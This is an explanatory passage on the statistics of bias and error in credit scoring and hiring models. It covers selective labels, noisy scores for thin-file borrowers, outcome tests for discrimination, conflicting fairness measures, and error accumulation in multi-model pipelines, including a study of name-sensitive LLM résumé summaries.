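Without random approvals, statisticians can look for a shadow variable, a recorded feature that predicts repayment but did not itself influence the lender's decision. Suppose people who have lived at one address for a long time repay more often, and the bank ignored this when it chose whom to accept. If long-term residents are still more common among accepted applicants than among otherwise similar rejected ones, the bank must have been selecting on something else related to repayment, and the size of the difference would show how strongly.

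Bücker and two colleagues used this approach on the German data in 2013, with months at the current address as the shadow variable. It had no detectable effect on the bank's decisions (p = 0.94), as the method requires. But when Bücker returned to the data in 2026, he found no detectable effect on repayment either (p = 0.57), so the variable carried almost no information about the missing outcomes. The 2013 analysis had estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for an applicant who would repay as for one with the same recorded features who would default. Bücker's approximate 95% range for that figure runs from 1.6 to about 630,000.

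None of the bank's 13 features would have worked, and Bücker argues that this follows from how banks design scorecards, the formulas that turn features into scores. A bank designs its scorecard to predict default, so the scorecard will use any feature that helps to do this, and that feature will then influence the decision.

He found the same obstacle in 1.8 million applications to the American company Lending Club in 2014, where the credit score affected acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment. Collecting more applications would not remove the obstacle.

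The argument has exceptions. A linear scorecard can't use a feature whose highest and lowest values both signal risk, so such a feature might serve as a shadow variable. But to recognize it, an analyst would need to know how the feature relates to default among all applicants, and the missing outcomes hide that relationship.

Bücker's result is consistent with the improvement at Monedo. Monedo's correction assumed that earlier scores reasonably predicted how rejected applicants would repay, and results from the randomly approved loans confirmed that the correction worked. The German bank has no such loans, so it would have to rely on the assumption without testing it.

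Even a mild departure from missing at random leaves few firm conclusions. In an analysis of the bank's existing customers, Bücker assumed that those who would repay could be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as those with the same record who would default. Of nine characteristics that had seemed to matter for repayment, only being in the worst class of credit bureau rating still had a clear direction at the 95% level.

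### Less precise scores for some borrowers

Noise is a separate fault. A credit score can be right on average for a group of people and still rank many of them in the wrong order. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this with the American credit reports of 50 million people. Nobody knows whether a rejected mortgage applicant would have repaid (the problem of selective labels), so they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the next two years.

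The AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for everyone else.

An invented example shows how noise can lead to refusals. In each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, 600 are safe, with a 2% chance of default, and 400 are risky, with a 20% chance. The lender accepts applicants whose expected default rate is at most 5%. The score labels applicants "good" or "bad" and is right for 90% of one group and 70% of the other.

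| | Score right for 90% | Score right for 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe applicants scored good | 540 | 420 |
| Risky applicants scored good | 40 | 120 |
| Expected default rate of those scored good | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| Applicants accepted | 580 | 0 |
| Safe applicants refused | 60 | 600 |

The groups are equally creditworthy, but a good score is weaker evidence in the second group, so a lender that knows this refuses everyone in it. A lender that didn't know would accept 540 of them and have nearly twice the default rate it expected. Noise can also help applicants. If the lender's limit on expected default rates were 15%, it would accept all 1,000 people in the second group, including the risky ones, because even those scored bad have an expected default rate of 13.0%. It would still refuse the 420 people scored bad in the first group, whose expected default rate is 17.4%.

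To estimate the effect on real mortgages, Blattner and Nelson built a statistical model of how lenders combine credit scores with other information. They needed to know how often borrowers default when they barely qualify for a loan. To find out, they used the Community Reinvestment Act, an American law under which regulators examine whether banks lend enough in poorer neighborhoods. Banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination, and the defaults on those extra loans show how well borderline borrowers repay.

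The random error in credit scores is an estimated 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. If scores were equally precise for both groups, the minority approval rate would rise by eight percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of that gain would come from lenders refusing fewer people they would have accepted had they known the true risk.

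Low-income applicants would gain only 0.8 points, although their scores are also imprecise. With more precise scores, lenders would identify good borrowers they now refuse, but also risky ones they now accept. The estimate for this group is also less certain because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to low-income applicants.

These figures depend on the model, which assumes that lenders are competitive and know how precise each applicant's score is. The estimates of borderline default rates come from refinancing rather than home purchases. The finding that scores are less precise doesn't depend on those assumptions, because it comes directly from the credit reports.

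### Thin files and the limits of better algorithms

Blattner and Nelson tried two changes to how they trained their models, and neither made a noticeable difference to the gap in accuracy between groups, with simple or complex algorithms. They used data on 364,979 mortgage applicants, with up to 219 features from credit reports. The first change was to train a separate model for each group, in case the same facts meant different things for different people. The second was to give the smaller group more weight, in case the larger one had dominated the training.

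The data here covered enough people but included too little information about each of them, whereas the heart-attack model in Suresh and Guttag's example improved when the researcher added more women to the data. Suppose two applicants each have one credit card, opened eight months ago, and no missed payments. One has paid rent on time for ten years and the other has been evicted twice. If the credit report doesn't include rent, their records are identical, and any formula must give them the same score.

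A credit record with too few entries to give a precise score is called a thin file. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which is also associated with less accurate scores. Such differences in their files explained about half the gap in accuracy between minority and other applicants.

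The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no previous default. Some of their missed payments may never have reached a credit bureau. Their first default may also be harder to predict if their incomes are less stable, in which case a fuller credit history would not help much.

Some people have no credit score. In 2015 the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, estimated how many adults had no credit record, a group it calls "credit invisible". In June 2025 it corrected its estimate for 2010 from 25.9 million to 13.5 million, or 5.8% of adults, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB issues correction of “credit invisibles” estimate* (2025). But the estimate of people with a record too sparse or too old to score rose by almost as much, so the correction mostly moved people from one group to the other.

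*CFPB & Credit Invisibles* (2025), a summary by the lenders' trade association AFSA, reports that by December 2020, 2.7% of adults had no credit record and 9.8% had one that couldn't be scored, about 32 million people in total. That figure leaves out people who have a score but an imprecise one, like those in Blattner and Nelson's study.

### Alternative data

Lenders could fill gaps in borrowers' records with "alternative data", which is information that isn't in an ordinary credit report, such as bank transactions, rent payments and mobile phone records. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) lists people without scores among those most likely to benefit, along with people whose scores are below or just short of prime, the level lenders consider low-risk. Lenders could use bank transactions to distinguish the two applicants with identical credit cards if they paid their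 rent by bank transfer. Bank transactions also show when income arrives, which an annual figure doesn't show.

When Blattner and Nelson removed everything except the credit score from lenders' decisions in their model, wrongful refusals rose more for disadvantaged applicants than for others. The other information lenders already use, such as the size of the loan relative to the property's value, therefore seems to help disadvantaged applicants. But adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit reports often omit, did not narrow the gap in accuracy between the groups.

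Evidence from Kenya suggests that new data can bring useful credit to people with little formal history. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites research by Bharadwaj and colleagues on M-Shwari, a mobile phone lending service. About 34% of eligible people borrowed, and access to the loans made households about six percentage points less likely to go without essentials after a financial setback. These figures don't measure how accurately the lender judged borrowers.

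*Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) draws on fieldwork among Kenyan lending startups. It describes companies that collected data by questionable means, including "SMS scraping", or extracting information from people's text messages. Staff then had to use their own ideas about local habits to decide what the data implied about a borrower. Such judgments can introduce new errors, and a feature based on them can become a proxy for ethnicity or religion, just as membership in a chess club can be a proxy for sex.

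Adding features can also worsen the problem of selective labels. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that the distortion from training only on accepted applicants may grow with the number of features, and their corrections helped most when there were many. A lender that adds bank transaction data still has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted.

*AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit-scoring model for small Malaysian firms that was trained on approved applicants and then used to score 264 rejected ones. The model rated none of them low-risk, and the paper concludes that the rejections were justified and that the model could be extended to applicants with little credit history. But the model had no data on whether the rejected firms would have repaid, so its scores show only that they resembled the riskier approved firms. Finding out whether they would default would have required lending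 to some of them.

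## When a difference between groups shows an error

In Blattner and Nelson's mortgage data, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. Critics often take a gap like this as proof that a lending system is biased. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The system approves group B less often than group A.
2. The two groups are equally likely to repay.
3. An unbiased system approves equally creditworthy groups at equal rates.
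4. Therefore the system is biased.

### Testing the premises

Approval rates depend on who applies. If a lender advertises in poorer neighborhoods and attracts more borderline applicants, its approval rate there can fall even though it is making more loans. It would have a higher rate if it discouraged the same people from applying.

Checking whether the groups are equally likely to repay is harder, because nobody observes whether refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers usually compare applicants with similar finances instead. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, did this with confidential records of American mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. But Black applicants' credit scores were over 40 points lower on average, and they tended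 to borrow more relative to what they owned. After adjusting for these and other risk factors, the researchers found that the gap in denial rates was two percentage points, compared with about eight in a similar study of lending in the early 1990s.

Even the remaining two points may not all be discrimination. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and federal agencies, which buy or guarantee most American mortgages, have software that recommends whether to approve a loan and does not use race or neighborhood. It recommended approval less often for minority applicants than for White applicants with the same recorded finances, presumably because of facts missing from the researchers' data, such as savings. Lenders that were lenient with White applicants had almost no unexplained gap, which suggests stricter lenders were responding to those missing facts.

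Adjusting for more factors doesn't always give a better answer. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders deny loans to people in minority neighborhoods. An analyst who compares only applicants from the same neighborhood will find no racial gap, because the lender discriminates by neighborhood.

The premise about equal approval rates can also fail. In the earlier example of noisy credit scores, a lender refused everyone in one of two equally creditworthy groups because its scores for that group were less precise. That is a fault, but the lender held both groups to the same standard.

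### Becker's outcome test

The economist Gary Becker (1993), in his *Nobel Lecture*, argued that researchers should ask whether loans to minority borrowers are more profitable than loans to White borrowers, instead of comparing approval rates. A prejudiced bank would accept White applicants who were only just profitable and turn away similar Black applicants, so its loans to Black borrowers would be more profitable on average.

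The outcome test rests on the idea that if one group is held to a higher bar, its members should outperform others once admitted. The test works for many kinds of selection. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, cites research on startups that had attracted one male investor's interest, in which those led by women outperformed those led by men. The test is attractive because it needs outcomes only for those who were accepted.

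Becker's reasoning applies to the applicants a lender only just accepts, but the available figures are usually averages over everyone it accepts. Suppose 500 people apply from each group, and the lender knows each applicant's chance of repaying.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 300 | 100 |
| 90% | 75 | 150 |
| 80% | 50 | 100 |
| 60% | 75 | 150 |

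The next table shows what happens if the lender always requires an 80% chance from group A but varies what it requires from group B.

| Group and bar | Approved | Repayment rate among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| A, 80% | 85% | 94.5% |
| B, 80% | 70% | 89.4% |
| B, 90% | 50% | 93.2% |
| B, 98% | 20% | 98.0% |

If the lender sets the same 80% bar for everyone, group A's borrowers repay more often, so the outcome test wrongly suggests that the lender is harder on group A. If the lender raises the bar for group B to 90%, it refuses 100 people in group B whom it would have accepted if they were in group A, yet the test still suggests that it is harder on group A. The test detects the discrimination against group B only when the lender raises that group's bar to 98%.

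Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) concluded from data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina that the problem can mislead researchers in practice as well as in theory.

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proposes a remedy that needs no extra data. The test indicates discrimination only if a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate among its borrowers. In the example, group B meets both conditions at the 98% bar. At 90% the test is inconclusive, so it misses some discrimination, but it does not identify the wrong group as favored.

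Suppose a lender applies the same bar to everyone. Group B's approval and repayment rates will both be lower if its members are less likely to repay on average, and both higher if they are more likely to. Lowering the bar for group B can't produce a lower approval rate with a higher repayment rate either, so that combination means group B faces a higher bar.

The test depends on an assumption about the applicants. As the chance of repaying increases, one group's share of the applicants with that chance must either never rise or never fall. The assumption can fail if the lender can tell good borrowers from bad ones much more easily in one group. In Gaebler and Goel's example, a lender requires a 50% chance of repayment from everybody. It approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The test wrongly indicates discrimination. However, the assumption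 held approximately in data from four real settings, including an online lender. In simulations based on those data, the test was nearly always right when it indicated discrimination.

Looking only at people exactly at the bar would not solve everything, because the scores contain noise. Arbuzov gives a formula for the gap in true quality between two groups' members at the bar:

gap = 2bλ + (1 − λ)(μ_D − μ_F)

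Here b is the number of points by which the decision maker's bias lowers the disfavored group's scores and raises the favored group's. λ is the scores' reliability, the share of their variation that reflects true quality, and μ_D and μ_F are the average true quality of the disfavored and favored groups. Suppose the averages are 50 and 60 and the reliability is 0.7. Even with no bias, members of the lower-average group who score at the bar are on average three points worse in true quality, because more of them got there by lucky errors. A bias that put this group's scores about 4.3 points further behind would cancel that difference, and the outcome test would not detect the bias.

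Repayment also differs from profit, which Becker wanted to measure. Bhutta and colleagues note that government guarantees cover much of the loss on American mortgages, and that some groups pay off their loans early more often than others. The test is also meant to detect lenders who give up profit because of prejudice. A lender that turned people away because their racial group defaulted more often might give up no profit, so it could pass the test while breaking the law.

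### Why measures of fairness conflict

Another approach is to compare a model's errors. In this example "positive" means a predicted default, and the lender refuses everyone it flags. The relation between the error rates in any group is:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who would default.
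- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of defaulters the model misses.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who would repay but whom the model flags.

Chouldechova derived this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools such as COMPAS that predict reoffending. It follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that in both groups half of a model's flags are correct and the model misses 40% of defaulters, but 20% of group A would default, compared with 10% of group B.

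| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 200 | 100 |
| Defaulters flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Repayers flagged | 120 | 60 |
| False-positive rate | 120 ÷ 800 = 15% | 60 ÷ 900 = 6.7% |

A person in group A who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group B, although a flag is equally accurate in both groups. The lender could equalize the false-positive rates at 15% by flagging 75 more repayers in group B, but only 31% of the flags there would then be right. Or it could reduce group A's rate to 6.7% while keeping half the flags right, but it would miss 73% of group A's defaulters instead of 40%.

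The model therefore can't have both equally accurate flags and equal error rates across these groups. It could if the groups had the same default rate or if it made no mistakes. Equal approval rates would not resolve the conflict. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains that when default rates differ, a useful model can't combine equal approval rates with equal error rates, or with scores that mean the same thing in every group.

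American credit scores are a real example. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt or bill in the next four years, compared with 47% of White people. By that measure, the scores were too favorable to Black people. But it is also true that among people with the same later repayment record, Black people had lower scores, which looks like bias in the opposite direction.

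Earlier studies had mixed results on the first finding. A study by VantageScore, the company behind the score, found no such bias, but it inferred race from postcodes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced it mainly to the use of postcodes. Blattner and Nelson also found no such bias, but only among mortgage applicants, who have better credit than the general population.

Views differ on which measure should come first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that the answer depends on how people use the score. If a flag only triggers a second look, equal false-negative rates may matter most. If it leads to detention, equal false-positive rates matter more, because each false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient needs a score that means the same thing for all of them.

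*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to agree is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. If 800 people who were certain to repay joined group A and the model flagged none of them, the group's false-positive rate would halve to 7.5%, even though the lender would treat everyone else as before. But a reliable borrower in group A still has a real complaint. They face a higher risk of refusal because more people who resemble them on paper default, and it doesn't help them that the flags are equally accurate.

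For lending, there is a good case for putting the accuracy of the scores first. If the same score means different risks in different groups, a lender with one cutoff will refuse some people who are safer than others it accepts. But the false-positive rates still show how often people who would repay are wrongly refused in each group, and better information can lower those rates. If 80% of flags were right and the model missed only 20% of defaulters in both groups, the false-positive rates would fall to 5% for group A and 2.2% for group B. Group A's rate would still be more than twice group B's, but far fewer people in either group would be wrongly refused.

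### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days.

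In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services analyzed nearly 400,000 applications from New York. It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. The bank could explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department.

Many of the couples believed that shared finances entitled them to the same terms, but the bank assessed each person's own credit file. In some cases only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. The regulator did criticize the bank's customer service, because customers had to wait six months to appeal their limits and staff couldn't explain the decisions. The law required the bank to give reasons only when it refused credit.

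The original complaints were weak evidence of a general bias against women, because couples in which the wife had the higher limit had little reason to post about it. Bakker and colleagues found almost no difference between the average credit scores of men and women. But the regulator compared men and women with similar credit files, so its result could not show whether the files fairly reflected how well each person would repay. If a woman had paid half of a mortgage in her husband's name, her file would not show those payments, and her limit could be too low even if the bank gave the same limit to men with the same file.

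### Better predictions and unequal prices

More accurate predictions can widen such gaps as well as narrow them. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups have identical credit files. In group A, 800 have a 5% chance of default and 200 have a 30% chance. In group B, 600 have a 5% chance and 400 have a 30% chance. A simple model can't distinguish between them, so it gives everyone the average of 12.5%, and a lender with a limit of 15% accepts them all. With a better model that can identify the risky borrowers, the lender accepts 80% of group A and 60% of group B. The new predictions are more accurate for every applicant, but they create a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups' acceptance rates.

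*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine learning models of default on American mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. The paper distinguishes two ways a better model can affect groups differently. It may find more complicated relationships between a borrower's finances and default, or it may combine permitted facts into a proxy for something the lender left out, such as race.

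The result depends on which gap one measures and which model one replaces. Bhutta and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that more sophisticated models could slightly reduce the gap in denials. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a machine learning model with a widely used credit score and found that the new model improved the standing of young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better. If the old score overstates the risk of people with sparse records, a more accurate one should help them.

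Some gaps have little to do with predicting default. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied interest rates on mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had taken over or that the government had insured. The lender bears little of the loss if these borrowers default, so differences in their risk should justify little difference in their rates. But Black and Latino borrowers paid, in total, over $450 million a year more than equally risky White borrowers would have.

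Fintech lenders, which rely more on online applications and algorithms, did not consistently have smaller racial gaps than other lenders. Their gaps were similar on the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller on government-insured loans from 2009 to 2015 and on insured refinancing loans in 2018 and 2019. The difference therefore persisted even without a loan officer. An algorithm with no data on race could still charge more to people who are unlikely to compare offers, and those people may more often be Black or Latino.

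Other estimates of the pricing gap are small. For 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained differences in interest rates that would add $1 to $2 to the monthly payment on a $200,000 loan. They also criticize Bartlett and colleagues for not accounting for credit scores when estimating that minority applicants were seven to ten percentage points more likely to be denied. This objection doesn't concern the finding on prices.

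### Three meanings of "biased"

Someone who calls a lending system biased may mean that its predictions are wrong, that they are right but reflect an earlier injustice, or that using them is unfair. These claims need different evidence and have different remedies.

To show that predictions are wrong, one has to compare them with actual outcomes or show that the records omit something relevant. For example, the New York State Department of Financial Services notes that payday lenders do not usually report the loans that customers repay, but unpaid ones often appear in credit reports. Repaying ten payday loans therefore does not help a person's credit record. The remedy is to collect the missing records.

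Better records do not help when the prediction is right but the borrower's difficulties began with an injustice. In 2012 the bank Wells Fargo settled a case with the federal government after an investigation showed that it had steered Black and Latino borrowers into expensive subprime mortgages while offering similar White borrowers cheaper loans. People with subprime loans are more likely to default than similar people with ordinary loans. Some of these borrowers may have defaulted because of the loan they were given, and a model could still correctly predict from the default that they would struggle again.

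It is usually harder to say how much of a gap began with an injustice. Bakker and colleagues found that by age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of White people had recently been at least 90 days late on a payment, most commonly for bills such as phone or electricity. Differences in income and wealth explained at most about a third of the gap. Among people with the same adult income, those who spent more of their childhood in places where residents paid on time were more likely to pay on time themselves. These causes mostly predate the lender's decision, so changing the lender's model would not remove them. The figures don't show how much of the gap is due to discrimination.

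Whether it is fair to use a correct prediction is partly a moral question. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) defines unfairness as discrimination that is wrong unless something justifies it, and accuracy is only one possible justification. If a lender could predict perfectly which customers would accept a high interest rate without comparing lenders, many people would still object to it charging those customers more. American law already bars lenders from using an applicant's sex or marital status, even if doing so would improve their predictions of who will repay.

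## Errors passed along a chain of models

The group comparisons so far cover one decision at a time, but an application often passes through several models before anyone decides on it. In hiring, one model may extract the facts from a résumé, another may summarize them, and a third may score the summary against the job description before a recruiter looks at the highest scores. Engineers call this a pipeline, meaning a series of steps in which each uses the output of an earlier one.

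A cascading error is a wrong result at a step that worked correctly on a wrong input it inherited, such as the rejection of a candidate whose job dates a parser misread. A better scoring model would reject the same candidate. (A "model cascade" is something else, an arrangement that sends easy cases to a cheap model and hard ones to a costly model.)

### Propagation, amplification and absorption

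A step that receives a wrong input may propagate the error (pass it on at about the same size), amplify it (make it larger) or absorb it (make it harmless). Which of these happens can depend on the applicant as much as on the software.

Suppose a lender's software reads payslips and understates everyone's income by 5%, so that $5,000 a month becomes $4,750. The next step divides each applicant's monthly debt payments by this income to get the debt-to-income ratio, which therefore comes out about 5% too high. The last step refuses anyone whose ratio is above an illustrative limit of 43%. The table shows three applicants who all earn $5,000.

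| Monthly debts | True ratio | Calculated ratio | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 30.0% | 31.6% | None (approved either way) |
| $2,140 | 42.8% | 45.1% | Refused instead of approved |
| $2,400 | 48.0% | 50.5% | None (refused either way) |

The 5% error puts the applicant with debts of $2,140 over the limit, which leads to a refusal, but doesn't change the decisions on the other two. The error changes the decision only for people whose true ratio is between 40.85% and 43%. If 4% of applicants are in that range, the software makes the error in every file but only 4% of decisions change, so the lender might never notice.

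A limit does less harm if the earlier steps pass on the margin of error in their results. If the lender knew that the software could misstate income by up to 5% in either direction, it could calculate that the second applicant's true ratio was between 42.8% and 47.3%. The limit falls inside that range, so the lender could ask for a bank statement before refusing.

### How small error rates add up

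Suppose the three programs in the hiring example are right 95%, 90% and 90% of the time when their inputs are correct. If εᵢ is the error rate of step i, the chance of a wrong final result is

P(wrong) = 1 − ∏(1 − εᵢ)

where ∏ means that the terms for all the steps are multiplied together. Here that gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 23%. Out of 10,000 résumés, the first program gets 500 wrong. The second gets 950 of the other 9,500 wrong, and the third gets 855 of the remaining 8,550 wrong, which makes 2,305 in total. Someone who tested each program separately on correct inputs would never see an error rate above 10%.

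The formula assumes that the steps' errors are independent, that no later step repairs them, and that a single error spoils the result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a theoretical paper on teams of AI systems, makes similar assumptions.

Errors often aren't independent, because an unusual résumé can confuse several programs. Only 10% of résumés would have any error if the three programs' errors overlapped as much as possible, and 25% would if they never overlapped. Independent errors therefore affect close to the largest possible share of résumés, although overlapping errors are harder on the few people they affect.

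Repairs can lower the total much further. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* describes a central checker that detects a fixed share of errors, d. If the checker also corrects the errors it detects, each step's error rate falls from εᵢ to εᵢ(1 − d). In the hiring example, a checker that corrected half the errors would cut the share of wrong results from 23% to 12%, and one that corrected 80% would cut it to 5%.

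If a model in a chain wrongly rejects a case and does not pass it on, later models cannot correct the error. In *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026) built a chain of three models to classify tweets. The first classifies whether a tweet is offensive, the second whether it has a target, and the third whether the target is a person or a group. About a fifth of the chain's errors began at the first model, and the later models could not correct them.

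The chain was still more accurate on all three questions than a single model trained to answer them together, although it had three times as many parameters and took 1.67 times as long. Splitting a decision into steps can therefore be worthwhile even though errors build up, because each model can specialize.

### Fair stages and unfair pipelines

Differences between groups build up in the same way. American agencies that enforce employment law use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence that the selection method may be discriminatory.

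Suppose a hiring process has four stages, and each one passes 90% of the people from group A who reach it and 85% of those from group B.

| After stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 85.0% | 0.944 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 72.3% | 0.892 |
| 3 | 72.9% | 61.4% | 0.842 |
| 4 | 65.6% | 52.2% | 0.796 |

Each stage alone easily meets the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.944, but the whole process narrowly fails it. An employer that bought each stage from a different vendor could have four satisfactory audits and a process that fails the rule as a whole. Failing the rule shows a gap in selection rates, which doesn't by itself prove an error.

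The gap doesn't have to grow at every stage. If the first stage requires more of group B, the members who pass may be stronger than average and pass the later stages more often.

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) examines when a decision process made up of fair stages is fair overall. It starts from the principle that equally qualified people should have the same chance of success whatever their group, and it allows for an employer that deliberately favors one group to correct an earlier bias. If every stage judges people by whether they could do the job, the effects of the stages multiply.

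In one example, 90 people from a majority group and 10 from a minority group apply for two jobs, and the groups are equally qualified. The employer interviews 20 people. If it makes minority applicants three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview, it interviews 15 people from the majority and five from the minority. If it then treats the interviewees equally, it hires an average of 1.5 people from the majority and 0.5 from the minority. It gets the same averages if it treats everyone equally at the interview stage and then makes minority interviewees three times as likely to be hired. If it makes minority applicants three times as likely to be interviewed but a third as likely to be hired after the interview, the averages are 1.8 and 0.2, the same as if it had treated the groups equally at both stages.

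The multiplication can fail when the stages use different standards. Bower and colleagues give the example of someone who has the skills for a job but a poor résumé, because nobody showed them how to write a good one. Suppose 100 people in each group could do the job, and 90 of them in group A but only 60 in group B have good résumés. A screening program passes 80% of the good résumés from each group and none of the poor ones, and interviewers then hire half of the able people they meet.

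The employer hires 36 of the able people in group A and only 24 of those in group B, even though the screening program treats good résumés from both groups alike and the interviewers do the same with able candidates. The interviewers can't do much about this gap because they never meet the able people whose résumés the program rejected. Bower and colleagues add that if only one or two people from a minority get interviews, even hiring all of them may not make the outcome fair.

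### Résumé summaries that change with the name

Language models can add a step to hiring by writing a few sentences about an applicant, which a recruiter or another model may read instead of the résumé. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested in *Bias in the Tails* whether an applicant's name changes this description and whether the change affects the next step.

The researchers created 1,073 artificial résumés, most of them in five variants, from realistic job histories and the US Department of Labor's lists of what people do in each occupation. They paired each résumé with three real job postings and gave it eight names, which suggested a man or a woman who was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B) then summarized every version twice, producing 982,656 summaries.

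Each summary was meant to have three sentences reporting facts from the résumé, then a fourth explaining how the applicant's experience matched the job. The researchers told the models to use neutral wording, and 99.6% of the summaries left out the first name. None contained a surname or a gendered pronoun, so a reader could rarely have guessed who a summary was about.

Changing the name hardly affected the facts or how positive the summaries sounded on average. The fourth sentence usually changed little too, but the three models other than GPT-4o-mini sometimes changed it a lot. These large changes were more common when the researchers changed the name than when they reran the same version.

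One of the largest changes was in Llama-3.1-8B's summary of an applicant for a chief executive's job. One sentence described the applicant as able to direct staff and work with the board when the name was an Asian woman's, but listed staff management and fiscal accountability when it was a Black man's. A program scored how much the wording presented the applicant as taking charge, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first version scored 0.08 and the second 0.90.

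To test whether such changes would affect a hiring decision, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rate applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. Each model read the résumé, a full summary written by Gemma, or only the summary's fourth sentence. The flip rate is the share of pairs of names in which one name's version of the résumé gets a score of at least 6 and the other's doesn't. For example, if three of the eight versions of a résumé reach 6, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are split this way, so the flip rate is 54%.

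| Judge | What it read | Flip rate | Cases where scores differed by 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 14.0% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence only | 10.2% | 20.6% |

When the judges read only the fourth sentence, their scores varied most, but the average scores of the eight groups were almost identical. The same name raised some applicants' scores and lowered others', so an audit that compared group averages would have found nothing wrong. When the judges read the résumés themselves, the groups' scores differed slightly but consistently, and Black and Hispanic women tended to score highest and White men lowest.

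Few employers would use the fourth sentence without the facts. With the full summary, the flip rate was higher than with the résumé for one judge and lower for the other, which suggests that the factual sentences removed much of the instability. But some remained. Among the 10% of cases in which the fourth sentence varied most in how far it presented the applicant as taking charge, scores differed by at least two points 15.2% of the time with the full summary, compared with 7.2% with the résumé.

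Some of the flips would have happened without changing the name, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. When changing the name made an unusually large difference to the fourth sentence, rerunning the model with the same name also made an unusually large difference in 72% to 88% of cases. So the name mostly affected summaries that were already unstable. But it had some effect of its own, since pairs of names suggesting different races generally produced more large changes than pairs suggesting the same race.

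An employer could therefore have the model summarize each résumé twice and have a person review any applicant whose two summaries differ substantially, without knowing anyone's race. Nghiem and colleagues estimate that this would identify about three quarters of the high-risk cases, but their figure comes from rerunning all eight versions of each résumé. An employer that reran only the real one would find fewer. They also suggest producing the facts and the evaluation in separate steps, so that the employer can monitor the evaluation more closely.

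The size of the effect in real hiring is uncertain because the résumés were artificial, the judges were models rather than recruiters, and all four models date from 2024.

### When a better model makes the system worse

Improving a weak step in a chain of models can make the final result worse. Suppose the lender's software understates both income and debts by 5%. An applicant with an income of $5,000 and debts of $2,200 has a true ratio of 44%. The software calculates $2,090 ÷ $4,750, which is also 44% because the two errors cancel out, and the lender correctly refuses the loan under its 43% limit. Its engineers then fix the income figure but not the debts. The ratio becomes $2,090 ÷ $5,000, or 41.8%, and the lender approves the loan.

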